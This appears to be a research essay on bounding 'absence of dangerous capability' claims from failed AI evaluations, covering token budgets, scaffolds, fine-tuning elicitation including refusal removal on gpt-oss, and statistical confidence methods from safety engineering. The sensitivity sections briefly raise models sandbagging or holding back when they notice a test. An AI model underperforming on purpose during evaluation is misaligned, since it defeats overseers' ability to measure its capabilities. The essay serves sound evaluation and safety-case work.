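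The team also compared one long run with ten shorter runs that had the same total budget. On Humanity's Last Exam, using ten shorter runs raised the chance of at least one success from 42 to 61 percent. On FrontierMath, the chance rose only from 62.5 to 65.3 percent, and three of the newer models did worse with ten runs. So the five attempts per task in the hypothetical test don't make up for a small budget in each attempt.

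Many published evaluations omit the information readers need to judge this. McFadyen and colleagues looked at 61 sources that report results on these benchmarks, and 42 did not give a token budget.

### Using the slope at the cap

If a model's score is still rising when its budget runs out, the test stopped before it found the limit. McFadyen and colleagues measure this with the slope over the last doubling of the budget:

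slope at the cap = (score at the cap − score at half the cap) / log10(2)

The slope is in percentage points per tenfold increase in tokens. If a model solves 57 percent of tasks within 25 million tokens and 60 percent within 50 million, the slope is 3/log₁₀(2), or about 10 points. The team counts a curve as flat if its slope is below 1 point.

On the capture-the-flag tasks, the performance of all ten models was still improving at 50 million tokens. From such a result, a developer could claim that a model fails certain tasks within 50 million tokens, but not that it would fail them with 500 million. An attacker might well be able to afford more tokens, since the study lists a cost cap of only about $80 for attempts at The Last Ones.

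However, a model needs few late successes to count as "still rising." Each model made 355 runs at the capture-the-flag tasks (71 tasks, five runs each), so two successes in the second half of the budget are enough to put the slope above 1 point. Other AISI results suggest the late gains are larger than that. The Decoder reports that about 8 percent of cyber tasks were solvable only with more than 10 million tokens, and some needed 50 million. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* found that performance on two simulated networks rose in proportion to the logarithm of the budget, with no plateau. If that pattern continues, every tenfold increase in the budget adds about the same number of points.

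A flat curve is harder to interpret. On The Last Ones, the curves flattened for two of the five models. Claude Mythos Preview, the newest, had completed most of the steps and had little left to gain. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the oldest, seems to have been too weak to use the extra tokens.

A curve that stays flat at zero gives the weakest support for a claim that a capability is absent. In the hypothetical test, the model solved nothing at either half or full budget, so its slope is zero. But no model that AISI tested could complete The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million tokens. An evaluator who had stopped at 10 million and recorded only complete attacks would have seen a flat line for every model, including those that succeeded with more tokens.

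The developer could avoid this problem by calculating the slope of partial progress instead, such as flaws found or steps completed. It could also run the 60 tasks on a stronger model and record how many tokens each success took. If the stronger model typically needs 20 million tokens, the weaker model's failure after 5 million is little evidence that it can't do the task. The weaker model would probably need even more than 20 million, since newer models used fewer tokens per success on four of the six benchmarks where the team compared them, including the capture-the-flag tasks.

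Sometimes the tasks, rather than the token budget, limit how much capability a test can measure. AISI measures its headline cyber trend with only 2.5 million tokens per task, yet it found that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 solved nearly all of its longest tasks.

The study used a single scaffold and deliberately simple methods, so its highest scores are lower bounds on the model's capability. A flat curve shows only that more tokens didn't help in that scaffold.

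### What a different scaffold adds

*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) held the models and questions fixed and changed the scaffold. GAIA is a benchmark of general-assistant tasks that require skills such as searching the web and reading files. Five models answered 139 questions at two levels of difficulty, with three attempts per question. The first scaffold was a ReAct loop. The second split the work between a planner, an actor and a rater, all copies of the same model. In the third, the model wrote a complete plan and then carried it out.

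The largest gap was 28 points, between Claude Opus 4.7's 56 percent on the harder level with ReAct and its 84 percent with the planner, actor and rater. An evaluator who had tried only ReAct would have concluded that the model failed nearly half of these questions, when it failed only 16 percent with the other scaffold. GPT-5.5's best scaffold beat its worst by only 6 points on the harder level.

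The 28-point gap excludes many runs that were interrupted by a fault on Anthropic's side. Counting them as failures halves the gap to 14. The ReAct scaffold also had a web browser instead of a search tool, and no text editor. The other two scaffolds had the same tools as each other and helped Opus by about the same amount, so the tools may explain much of the difference. If so, the elaborate division of labour wasn't what helped, but the gap would be just as relevant to an absence claim, because an attacker can change the tools too. Starace also ran every model with reasoning turned off, and the gaps might differ with it on.

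No scaffold was best for every model. The scaffold that planned first gave Gemini 3.1 Pro its best score on the harder level, 86 percent, but Claude Haiku 4.5 scored only 23 percent with it on the easier level.

Average scores can also hide differences in which tasks a model solves. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) found such differences on CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce published research from its code and data. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 82.1 percent in each of two scaffolds, but the results differed on 12 of the 39 tasks. Choosing the best available scaffold for each task would have raised the score to 100 percent.

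Some of this gain comes from trying again. Each scaffold had seven failures, and if the two sets were unrelated, chance would produce between 11 and 12 disagreements, almost exactly the number observed. A second run in the same scaffold might have solved many of the same tasks. To separate the effect of retrying from the effect of changing scaffolds, an evaluator would have to compare one run in each of several scaffolds with the same total number of runs in the best one.

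METR found no benefit from switching to well-known commercial scaffolds. *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compares METR's own general-purpose scaffolds with those two products, which Anthropic and OpenAI optimised for their own models. It measures the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete. Across repeated resamples of the results, Opus 4.5 did better in Claude Code than in METR's ReAct scaffold 50.7 percent of the time, and GPT-5 did better in Codex than in METR's more elaborate scaffold only 14.5 percent of the time.

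The researcher also checked whether Claude Code had run out of tokens, but raising its budget from 8 million to 32 million barely changed the preliminary result. Still, both products are mainly for people who check in on the work, and here they ran alone. GPT-5 in Codex sometimes ended by offering further help, even though there was no user to reply. The comparison is good evidence that METR's scaffolds weren't far behind two popular products, but weaker evidence about how they compare with a scaffold that an attacker had built for one kind of attack.

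### Fine-tuning as elicitation

OpenAI ran an unusually thorough fine-tuning test before releasing its gpt-oss models in August 2025. Because anyone could download and retrain the models, their behaviour as released was a poor guide to what attackers could do. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues therefore tried to make the larger model as dangerous as possible in biology and cybersecurity (*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, 2025). They assumed an attacker who had technical expertise, good training infrastructure and perhaps millions of dollars for computation, but who couldn't build such a model from scratch.

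The team first trained the model to stop refusing. It then trained one version on biology tasks with web browsing, and another on capture-the-flag challenges with a terminal and a browser. For the cyber version, it kept the professional-level challenges out of training and used them for the final test.

Biology scores rose substantially on many tests. The released model scored zero on one set of long-form questions because it refused to answer, while the fine-tuned version beat the human expert baseline. Most of the improvement in biology came from ending refusals and from browsing, though some came from greater ability. The model remained below the experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols, even after training aimed at that weakness.

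In cybersecurity, fine-tuning made little difference. Scores on the professional challenges rose slightly, but within the margin of error, and no version solved any of the simulated networks without hints. Wallace and colleagues also tried training on another model's successful solutions and having the model choose among several possible next steps, but neither method added more than 4 points. The original model had never refused the cyber tasks, so there were no refusals to remove, and browsing produced useful information only 4 percent of the time. Many failures came from general weaknesses such as poor time management and giving up too soon.

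Giving the model more attempts might have achieved what training didn't. Wallace and colleagues estimated, by extrapolating from their results, that the model would solve 75 percent of the professional challenges at least once given 367 attempts at each. Making that many attempts is practical only where failures don't alert the target.

The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that even the fine-tuned model did not reach OpenAI's "High" capability level in either domain. This is much stronger evidence that the capability is absent than a test of the released model would have been, but it still isn't a true worst case. Wallace and colleagues say that their training data were limited and contained no real zero-days, that their scaffolds were simple, and that restoring the biology data removed from the original training might have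 helped.

The small cyber gain may be specific to models like gpt-oss. OpenAI had already trained it extensively with similar methods, so further training had less to add. In April 2026, METR reported a larger relative gain in an ability that developers may not have trained directly: following instructions about how to write out reasoning. A small amount of fine-tuning raised the average success rate of four models from 2.9 to 8.8 percent on tasks unlike the training examples. If a developer avoids training a model on dangerous tasks, an attacker's fine-tuning could improve the model's performance on them more.

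### Do gaps shrink as models improve?

On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software issues, scaffolds seem to matter less than they used to. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) compares scores from a minimal scaffold with the best scores developers reported using their own scaffolds. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the scores were 52.8 and 63.7 percent, a gap of 11 points. The gap was 8 points for Claude Sonnet 4 and 4 points for Claude Opus 4.5.

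This evidence is weaker than it looks, partly because higher scores leave fewer failures for a better scaffold to fix. Measured as a share of the issues that the minimal scaffold failed, the gains from the developers' scaffolds were 23, 22 and 18 percent, a much gentler decline. The 52.8 percent score is also doubtful. Bulut (2026), in *Model or Scaffold?*, excluded the run behind it because the published task-by-task results were inconsistent with the reported score.

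On harder tests, the gains from better scaffolds don't consistently shrink as models improve. Starace predicted that more capable models would depend less on their scaffolds. Excluding the faulty runs, that was true of Anthropic's models on the easier GAIA questions, where the gap fell from 25 points for Haiku to 13 for Sonnet and 3 for Opus. On the harder questions, the gaps were 26, 22 and 28. *Unlocking Model Potentials Through Adaptive Multi-Agent Scaffolding for Efficient Issue Resolution* (2026) introduced a scaffold that added 3.6 points to a strong score on SWE-bench Verified. On the harder SWE-Bench Pro, it beat an existing scaffold by 18.5 points with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The gains may therefore depend less on how advanced a model is than on how much of the test it can already do.

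Newer models seem to gain more from extra compute. On AISI's capture-the-flag tasks, newer models almost always improved faster as their budgets rose. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models levelled off early, while later ones generally kept improving. But the larger gains come mostly from single long runs. On all five of the main benchmarks, newer models tended to gain less from splitting a budget across separate runs.

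These trends are compatible. Older models needed a scaffold to make them plan, check their work and recover from mistakes. If newer models do more of this unaided, an elaborate scaffold adds less, and extra tokens are more useful because the model is less likely to waste them. But the evidence comes from separate experiments, since Starace varied the scaffold without systematically varying the token budget, and McFadyen and colleagues varied the budget with one scaffold. The gains from scaffolds and tokens also overlap, because a model can't use 50 million tokens unless its scaffold lets it keep working after its context window fills up.

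A developer testing a new model for cyber capability is probably better off increasing the budget first. The GAIA results are a good reason to also try a second scaffold, which Starace notes is cheap.

### Academic papers about older models

Many academic evaluations also test models that are already out of date. *Frontier Lag* audited 18,574 papers published between January 2022 and April 2026. It compares the models in each paper with the best model publicly available at the time of testing, using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale with GPT-5 at 150.

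In the September 2026 version of the audit, the median paper is 10.45 points behind. That is about 1.3 times the distance between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. The gap is growing by about 4 points a year.

Most papers don't say when testing was done, so the audit had to estimate the date. Among the 746 papers that give the date and test a model with a score on the index, the median gap is only 3.52 points. These papers may be more careful than most, so 3.52 could be too low for the whole literature, but the difference is a reason not to rely heavily on the larger number.

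This gap comes from comparing different models, so it isn't an elicitation gap in the usual sense. But a reader who wants to know what "AI" can't do has to allow for both kinds of gap, and the audit estimates that 52.5 percent of abstracts present their conclusions as being about AI in general. The audit also shows how small losses from weak elicitation could add up. If each of nine choices, such as the scaffold or the reasoning setting, preserved 95 percent of a model's performance, only 63 percent would remain. This calculation assumes that the losses are independent, but in practice a longer budget might make up for a plain scaffold.

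### From known gaps to untested domains

A gain of 10 points means something different for a model that starts at 50 percent than for one that starts at 1 percent. Such gains can be compared using odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. The first row of the table comes from *AI4AI at Test-Time* (Qian, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), in which stronger models wrote scaffolds for a weaker one without training it. The third row comes from earlier work by Pimpale and colleagues that Starace cites.

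| Change in elicitation | Model and test | Scores | Odds multiplied by |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Scaffold written by a stronger model | GPT-5.4-mini, questions about other people's beliefs and goals | 49% to 91% | 10.5 |
| Best of three scaffolds instead of the worst | Claude Opus 4.7, harder GAIA questions | 56% to 84% | 4.1 |
| High instead of low elicitation effort | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, SWE-bench Verified | 33% to 62% | 3.3 |
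| A small amount of fine-tuning | Four models, control over their written reasoning | 2.9% to 8.8% | 3.2 |
| Newer scaffold | Claude Sonnet 4.5, SWE-Bench Pro | 44% to 62% | 2.1 |
| Developer's scaffold instead of a minimal one | Claude Sonnet 4, SWE-bench Verified | 65% to 73% | 1.4 |
| Developer's scaffold instead of a minimal one | Claude Opus 4.5, SWE-bench Verified | 77% to 81% | 1.3 |

The top row is an extreme case. Much of the gain came from scaffolds that solved parts of the problem in ordinary code, so the language model had less to do. For safety, it hardly matters whether the model or the scaffold solves the problem. A weak model that anyone can download might become more useful to attackers when stronger models can write scaffolds for it.

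These cases aren't a random sample. Researchers who introduce a new scaffold have an incentive to report a large gain, and null results like METR's may be less likely to be published. Most of the tests involve coding or question answering, which are easy to grade.

Bulut's analysis of public results is less selective, though it covers only coding. On SWE-bench Verified, 35 runs covered ten models and ten scaffolds with enough overlap to separate their effects. The model accounted for 81 percent of the variation in ability, the scaffold for 14 percent and the pairing of the two for 5 percent. In Bulut's statistical model, a scaffold and pairing one standard deviation better than average would multiply the odds of success by about three. That would raise a 50 percent chance to about 75 percent, but a 1 percent chance only to about 3 percent. The estimate is rough because the scaffold's true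 share could be anywhere from 2 to 39 percent.

Bulut also predicted the scores of 36 runs in which a known model was paired with a known scaffold for the first time. The predictions missed by 7.4 points on average. Simply using the model's average score in other scaffolds did just as well, missing by 7.2. So on a familiar benchmark, an evaluator can estimate a model's score in a known scaffold it hasn't yet used to within several points on average.

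Nothing comparable exists for predicting the gap in a new domain, and the evidence suggests that the gap on one set of tasks poorly predicts the gap on another. OpenAI fine-tuned the same model in two domains and got a large gain in biology but no clear gain in cybersecurity. Opus 4.7's score differed between scaffolds by 3 points on the easier GAIA questions and by 28 points on the harder ones. A much larger token budget raised scores on Humanity's Last Exam but barely changed them on HealthBench.

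Zero scores are a further difficulty, because multiplying odds of zero by any number still gives zero. For the hypothetical test, the developer would first have to assume a small success rate, such as the upper bound, and then adjust it using an elicitation gap measured elsewhere.

A better approach is to measure the gap in the domain of interest, using tasks easy enough that the model solves some of them. The developer could write 40 simpler cyber tasks, check that the model solves about half, then rerun them with ten times the tokens, a second scaffold and a fine-tuned version of the model. If the score rose from 50 to 75 percent, the odds of success would have tripled. The effect on the original 60 tasks could be larger, as it was for Opus on the harder GAIA questions, so the developer should treat the tripling as a starting point, not a maximum.

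## Combining the doubts into one stated bound

The developer in the hypothetical test has an upper bound of 4.9 percent from 60 failures. It also estimates that the tasks represent 70 percent of the threat, and results on easier tasks suggest that better elicitation would triple the odds of success. The developer would be wrong to treat the doubt about elicitation as extra random error and just make the error bar a bit longer.

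### Why elicitation error is not like noise

Independent random errors partly cancel because each is about as likely to raise the score as to lower it. Statisticians therefore add their variances instead of the errors themselves. Errors of 3 points and 4 points combine to 5 points, because 3² + 4² = 5². Averaging over more tasks shrinks random error for the same reason.

Poor elicitation mostly lowers a model's score. A small token budget can stop a model from solving a task it could otherwise solve, but won't help it solve a task beyond its ability. Some faults raise scores, such as contamination or a grader that accepts a cheat. But a test with no successes has no false successes, so the only errors left to consider are those that hide a capability.

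These errors don't average out either. If a badly designed tool lowers the model's score by 10 points, it does so whether the test has 60 tasks or 6,000. A developer who mistook this for independent noise on each task would divide 10 by the square root of 60 and report an error of 1.3 points.

The developer should therefore raise the bound to allow for better elicitation before combining it with anything else. The developer will still be unsure how far to raise it, because better elicitation might only double the odds, or raise them tenfold, instead of tripling them. This uncertainty affects all the tasks at once, so adding tasks doesn't reduce it.

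### The calculation for the 60 tasks

The developer also needs an upper bound on the model's success rate in the untested 30 percent of the threat. Suppose the developer can defend a bound of 20 percent that holds even under strong elicitation.

| Step | Calculation | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Upper bound from 60 failures | 1 − 0.05^(1/60) | 4.9% |
| The same bound as odds | 0.0487 / 0.9513 | 0.051 |
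| Odds with better elicitation | 3 × 0.0512 | 0.154 |
| Upper bound on covered scenarios | 0.154 / 1.154 | 13% |
| Contribution of covered scenarios | 0.7 × 13.3% | 9.3 points |
| Contribution of untested scenarios | 0.3 × 20% | 6 points |
| Upper bound on the whole threat | 9.3 + 6 | 15% |

The developer triples the odds instead of the rate because tripling a rate of 50 percent would give an impossible 150 percent.

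If the developer got the 20 percent limit by running 14 extra tasks in its ordinary scaffold, that limit needs the same correction as the main result. Tripling the odds raises it to 43 percent, which raises the bound on the whole threat from 15 to 22 percent.

### From 95 percent confidence to 76

The 95 percent confidence behind the 4.9 percent bound covers only the luck of the draw. The calculation treats the tripling, the 70 percent and the 20 percent as facts. Suppose the developer thinks there is an 80 percent chance that all its premises hold, including that the grading was right and the 60 results were independent. Then its confidence in the 15 percent bound is at least

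0.80 × 0.95 = 0.76

Confidence is "at least" 76 percent because the bound might be true even if a premise is false. If it were always true in those cases, confidence would be 96 percent. More tasks of the same kind could raise the 95 percent towards 100, but they couldn't raise the minimum confidence above 80 percent.

Multiplying the 95 percent by a degree of belief in the premises makes sense only if the 95 percent is the probability that the bound is true. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) explains that in classical statistics it describes only how rarely a result this clean would occur if the true rate were worse than the bound. For the Bayesian bound of 4.8 percent, which comes from a flat prior, the 95 percent is the probability that the bound is true. Using 4.8 instead of 4.9 still gives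 a total of 15 percent, but the prior becomes one more premise.

The 80 percent also has to be the developer's belief *after* seeing the results, because a broken test would produce 60 failures in a row. Suppose the developer initially thought there was a 10 percent chance that its grader was rejecting everything, and a 50 percent chance that a working test would produce no successes. After 60 failures, the chance of a broken grader is 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.90 × 0.50), or 18 percent. That alone would account for nearly all of the 20 percent doubt.

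### What a failed test is worth

Capability thresholds often pose a yes-or-no question: does the model have the capability or not? To answer it, the developer needs a prior probability that the model has it, π, and the test's sensitivity, s. If models without the capability always fail, Bayes' rule gives

probability of the capability after a failed test = π(1 − s) / (π(1 − s) + 1 − π)

If 30 of 100 models like this one have the capability, a test with 90 percent sensitivity misses three of them. The 70 incapable models also fail the test, so three of the 73 models that fail, or 4 percent, are capable. A test with 50 percent sensitivity misses 15 capable models, so 15 of the 85 that fail, or 18 percent, are capable.

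| Prior probability | After failing a test with 20% sensitivity | 50% sensitivity | 90% sensitivity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 8% | 5% | 1% |
| 30% | 26% | 18% | 4% |
| 50% | 44% | 33% | 9% |

The assumption that incapable models always fail matters little here. If one in ten of them passed by mistake, the 18 percent would become 19. Sensitivity matters far more, and the 60 failures provide no information about it. To measure it, the developer would have to run the test on models it knows to be capable, and there are few of those. Even if the test caught all five such models, its true sensitivity could be as low as 55 percent (0.05^(1/5)) at 95 percent confidence. A prior of 30 percent would then fall only to 16 percent. This check also assumes that the new model cooperates as well as the known ones did. If it is sandbagging, the sensitivity could be close to zero.

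### A second test with the same weaknesses

The developer then adds a second test, also with 50 percent sensitivity. If its weaknesses are independent of the first test's, it catches about half of the 15 capable models the first test missed. That leaves 7.5 capable models for every 70 incapable ones, so the probability that a model that passes is capable falls from 18 to 10 percent.

But suppose the first test missed the 15 models because they ran out of tokens, and the second test has the same token limit. The second test will miss them again, and the probability will stay at 18 percent. If it instead catches only three of them, the probability is 15 percent. Two tests can also miss the same models because they share a scaffold or grader, or because a model holds back whenever it notices a test.

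Bloomfield and Rushby (2022), in *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0*, a report about safety arguments for systems such as aircraft software, derive a general rule for this. A second result multiplies confidence in a claim by

P(second result, if the claim is true and given the first result) / P(second result, given the first result)

A model that lacks the capability is certain to fail the test, so the top of the fraction is 1. After the model fails one test, the developer is 82 percent confident that it lacks the capability. If the tests' weaknesses are independent, the chance of a second failure is 91 percent, and seeing one raises the developer's confidence to 90 percent (82 divided by 0.91). If the second failure was certain anyway, the bottom of the fraction is also 1, and the developer's confidence stays at 82 percent.

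They advise looking for evidence that would be surprising if the claim were false. After software has passed many tests, another pass surprises nobody, so they suggest a different kind of evidence, such as an analysis of the code. Similarly, if an AI model has failed in one scaffold, its developer would learn more from fine-tuning the model, or from giving it to a skilled attacker to work with, than from running another 60 tasks in that scaffold.

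### The chance that the argument itself is flawed

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, gave the general form of the step from 95 to 76 percent. They were writing about catastrophes, such as the fear that a particle collider might destroy the Earth. When experts report a probability of one in a billion, they are giving the probability *if their argument is sound*. With X for the catastrophe and A for a sound argument, the probability that matters is

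P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Suppose there is a one in a thousand chance that the argument is flawed, and a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe if it is. The total chance of catastrophe is then just over one in a million, a thousand times the reported figure, and almost all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw.

One in a thousand is probably too low an error rate for expert arguments. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between one in 1,000 and one in 100 biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal got the scrutiny of the top ones. They also discuss a safety argument that put one risk from the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider in New York below two in a billion per year. The argument had about 30 steps, so a one in 10,000 chance of error per step would give it a 0.3 percent chance of being wrong. Two researchers did find a flaw in it, after the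 collider had been running for five years. The argument relied partly on the Earth's survival so far as evidence of safety, but people could only ever find themselves on a planet that had survived.

They suggest looking for errors separately in the theory, the model and the calculation. For the 60-task test, the theory might be that an attacker needs to be able to write exploits. The model includes the tripled odds and the assumption that the tasks are independent. A grader that rejects working exploits would be a calculation error. The developer could then estimate how likely each kind of error is, which is easier than guessing at 80 percent for everything together.

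Ord and colleagues accept that errors can generally make the catastrophe less likely as well as more likely, but if the estimate is already one in a billion, nearly any other value is higher. They also say that the correction hardly matters for moderate probabilities, and in their example it changes 10 percent to 10.001 percent. That holds when flaws are rare, but in the 60-task example the chance of a flaw is 20 percent. If the 15 percent bound is wrong half the time when a premise fails, its total chance of being wrong is 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 50%, or 14 percent. Ten of those 14 percentage points come from possible flaws in the premises, so even a perfect sample of tasks would remove only four.

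No argument can fully allow for its own flaws, so it helps to have a second one that doesn't share them. The safety report for the Large Hadron Collider argued that any black holes it produced would decay, that stable ones would probably be unable to shed their electric charge, and that even stable, neutral ones would grow too slowly to matter, or else black holes like them would already have destroyed stars that astronomers can still see. Each later argument applies if the one before it is wrong. Many claims that a model lacks a dangerous capability rest on only one argument, which depends on a single set of tests.

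*Probing the Improbable* has had some influence outside physics. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) applies its argument to a physicist's spoken estimate that a black-hole disaster had a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰. The chance that somebody made a mistake is much larger than that.

### Assuming the worst about the prior

Engineers who certify software for nuclear reactors or aircraft also have to draw conclusions from long runs of tests without a failure, which correspond to the developer's run of tests without a success. In *Towards a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-based Systems*, Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues expected that such cases would still involve expert judgement because of what they call "the inevitability of uncertainty". Their method, conservative Bayesian inference, limits how much the experts have to judge.

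Ordinary Bayesian inference requires a complete prior, with a probability for every possible success rate. In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor specifies only the parts of the prior they can defend, then reports the worst result from any prior consistent with those parts.

Suppose the developer can defend only one statement about its model before the test: there is a 70 percent chance that its success rate is 1 percent or less. It wants to know how confident it can be, after 60 failures, that the rate is 5 percent or less. The worst prior puts the 70 percent at exactly 1 percent, where 60 failures are less likely than at any lower rate. It puts the other 30 percent just above 5 percent, where 60 failures are as likely as they can be while the claim is false. The result is

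(0.7 × 0.99^60) / (0.7 × 0.99^60 + 0.3 × 0.95^60) = 97%

So even the worst prior leaves the developer very confident, but that depends on the gap between 1 and 5 percent. If the developer can say only that it is 70 percent confident of a rate of 5 percent or less, its confidence after 60 failures is still 70 percent. The worst prior now puts all the probability at or just above 5 percent, where the failures are equally likely whether the claim is true or false. The test therefore helps only if the developer can already rule out some of the rates close to 5 percent.

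Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, solve the related problem of predicting future tests. They emphasise that a prior is conservative only relative to a particular claim, so a developer can't use one pessimistic prior for everything. Suppose the developer is again 70 percent confident that the model's success rate is at most 1 percent, but now asks how likely the model is to fail all of the *next* 60 tasks as well. By their formula the worst-case answer is 50 percent, and the worst prior now puts the remaining 30 percent of the probability at a success rate of about 2.3 percent instead of just above 5 percent.

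A flat prior also gives about 50 percent. This matches a rule of thumb in *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) that after n hours without a failure, and with no other information, the chance of another n hours without one is about a half. So 60 failed attempts are much less reassuring when an attacker plans to try 60 more targets.

Aircraft makers can do better because they have other information. Bloomfield and Rushby's 2022 report shows that if engineers are 90 percent sure the software has no serious faults, there is at least a 90 percent chance that it will last any number of flights without a serious failure. The engineers' confidence comes largely from how they designed and checked the software. Bloomfield and Rushby warn that AI systems built by machine learning may lack the structure that could justify such confidence. An AI developer would need some other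 basis for believing that a model's success rate is zero rather than just small.

Salako and Zhao extend the method to doubts about independence. In their example, assessors want to show that a reactor's safety software fails less than once in 10,000 demands. Each assessor allows a 5 percent chance that test results are positively correlated, so that successes tend to come in runs. As clean results accumulate, worst-case confidence rises to a peak and eventually falls towards zero, because tests that were too easy or failed to detect errors would also produce long clean runs. Correlation can greatly change how likely a clean result is. An AI model with a 10 percent success rate would fail all 60 tasks in a test about 0.2 percent of the time if the results were independent, but 90 percent of the time if every task always had the same result.

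The worst prior usually isn't anyone's real opinion. For example, it may put all the probability on two exact success rates. Salako and Muhammad agree that such priors don't represent the assessor's beliefs as such. These priors are useful when the worst answer is still acceptable. Otherwise, the developer learns only that its stated beliefs are too weak to support the claim.

### Rules for combining confidence

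In their 2022 report, Bloomfield and Rushby break an argument into smaller claims, ask assessors how confident they are in each, and combine the answers. If all the claims have to be true, the confidences can be multiplied or the doubts can be added up. Adding the doubts is more cautious because it doesn't require the claims to be independent. For confidences of 95 and 80 percent, multiplying gives an overall confidence of 76 percent and adding the doubts gives 75 percent, so the choice hardly matters in the 60-task example. It matters more in longer arguments. With six claims at 90 percent each, the results are 53 and 40 percent.

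Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, applied both rules to part of the cyber template by Goemans and colleagues. That part had only seven components, but reaching 95 percent confidence overall required 99.3 percent confidence in each. They doubted that anyone could be that confident, especially in judgements about the future. If they are right, a developer that announces high confidence in a whole absence claim has probably not multiplied together its confidence in every component.

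There is another possibility, which is that the rules are too harsh. In December 2025, Bloomfield and Rushby, in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, withdrew their general recommendation of both. They now choose a rule according to how the claims relate:

- When each claim depends on the ones before it, they multiply conditional probabilities. This fits the premises of an absence claim, since good coverage can't make up for a broken grader.
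- When claims cover separate parts of a problem, they take a weighted average, much as the coverage formula does.
- When claims support the same conclusion in different ways, they multiply the *doubts*, as long as the claims are independent. Testing that leaves 5 percent doubt and code analysis that leaves 10 percent together leave 0.5 percent.

The last rule is the one developers could most easily abuse. Two independent claims at 49 percent confidence give 74 percent together. Without independence, the combined confidence could be anywhere from 49 percent, if both claims remove the same doubts, to 98 percent, if they remove entirely different ones. Likewise, two tests with 50 percent sensitivity could together catch anywhere from 50 to 100 percent of capable models, so the 10 percent calculated above could be anywhere from 0 to 18 percent. Bloomfield and Rushby also multiply the result by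 the assessor's confidence that the claims are independent. If that confidence is 90 percent, the 99.5 percent from testing and code analysis falls to 89.5 percent.

Bloomfield and Rushby insist on checking an argument's logic before calculating anything. An earlier critique by Graydon and Holloway examined 12 ways of quantifying confidence and found that all of them could give implausible results. In some, 19 strong claims could hide one very weak one. Bloomfield and Rushby hold that an argument with a claim that weak has already failed, whatever the average confidence across its claims.

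The three approaches deal with different parts of the problem, so a developer could use all of them on one claim. The formula from *Probing the Improbable* allows for the failure of the whole argument, conservative Bayesian inference deals with an incomplete prior, and Bloomfield and Rushby's rules combine doubts about particular premises. In their 2025 report, Bloomfield and Rushby arrive at the same formula as *Probing the Improbable*, with risk in place of probability.

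### Three ways to state the result

A developer can report its conclusion as a probability distribution, a worst-case interval or a verbal grade.

| Form | What it might look like for the 60 tasks | Main drawback |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Probability distribution | Average success rate of about 5%, with a probability for every other rate | Needs a full prior and a distribution for each uncertain input |
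| Worst-case interval | 0% to 15%, or 0% to 39% with no limit on the untested scenarios | Doesn't distinguish likely values from barely possible ones |
| Verbal grade | "Low" | Different readers understand it differently |

The 5 percent average comes from a flat prior, tripled odds and a guess that the model would succeed 5 percent of the time in untested scenarios. It is a third of the 15 percent bound because the bound uses a pessimistic value at each step. Estimating expected harm requires the average, because the bound would overstate the harm.

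The interval is easier for outsiders to check because they can see which assumption produced which part of it and replace any assumption they reject. It is therefore the better form for a public claim, provided that the developer also states how confident it is in the premises.

Verbal grades have a poor record when used alone. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) cite the planning of the Bay of Pigs invasion, in which people took the phrase "fair chance" to mean different things. But they also cite the Challenger disaster, in which NASA's managers relied on reassuring numbers over engineers' worries about seals in cold weather. As a compromise, Diemert and Weber's *Certus* (2025) lets assessors express confidence in ordinary vague terms, each of which stands for a fuzzy range of numbers that software can combine.

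Many safety professionals would rather not use numbers at all. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) lists barriers that its participants described, including inadequate guidance and doubt about whether to trust the assessed confidence itself. Rushby notes that the outside reviewers of Google DeepMind's safety case used Assurance 2.0, Bloomfield and Rushby's method, which puts sound logic first and treats numbers as a supplement. Bloomfield, Littlewood and Wright (2007), however, argued in *Confidence* that risk assessment needs a number for confidence in a claim. This seems right for an absence claim, because a reader can't tell whether "low" means a 5 percent or a 25 percent chance of being wrong.

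### The objection that the inputs are invented

Nobody measured the 70 percent coverage, the 20 percent limit, the 80 percent chance that the premises hold, or the 30 percent prior, so a critic could fairly say that the developer has turned guesses into a precise-looking answer.

One reply is that guessing is unavoidable. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues that risk managers often have to work with rough and disputed expert probabilities, because doing nothing is also a choice. A developer that releases a model without writing down a coverage figure has still acted as if coverage were good enough.

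A better reply is to vary the guesses and see what changes. Bloomfield and Rushby do this with an example whose probabilities they describe as "plucked from the air". In it, a faulty program passes its tests 33 percent of the time, mostly because the procedure for judging the results is unreliable. Requiring a specification that is easier to test against cuts this to 13 percent. Trying out these numbers showed where to look for the weakness. Barrett and colleagues also found that trying to produce numbers for their AI case could improve the argument, although credible ones were hard to get.

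This table does the same for the 60 tasks, with coverage held at 70 percent.

| Limit on success in untested scenarios | Odds unchanged | Odds tripled | Odds multiplied by ten |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 5% | 11% | 25% |
| 20% | 9% | 15% | 30% |
| 50% | 18% | 24% | 39% |
| No limit (100%) | 33% | 39% | 54% |

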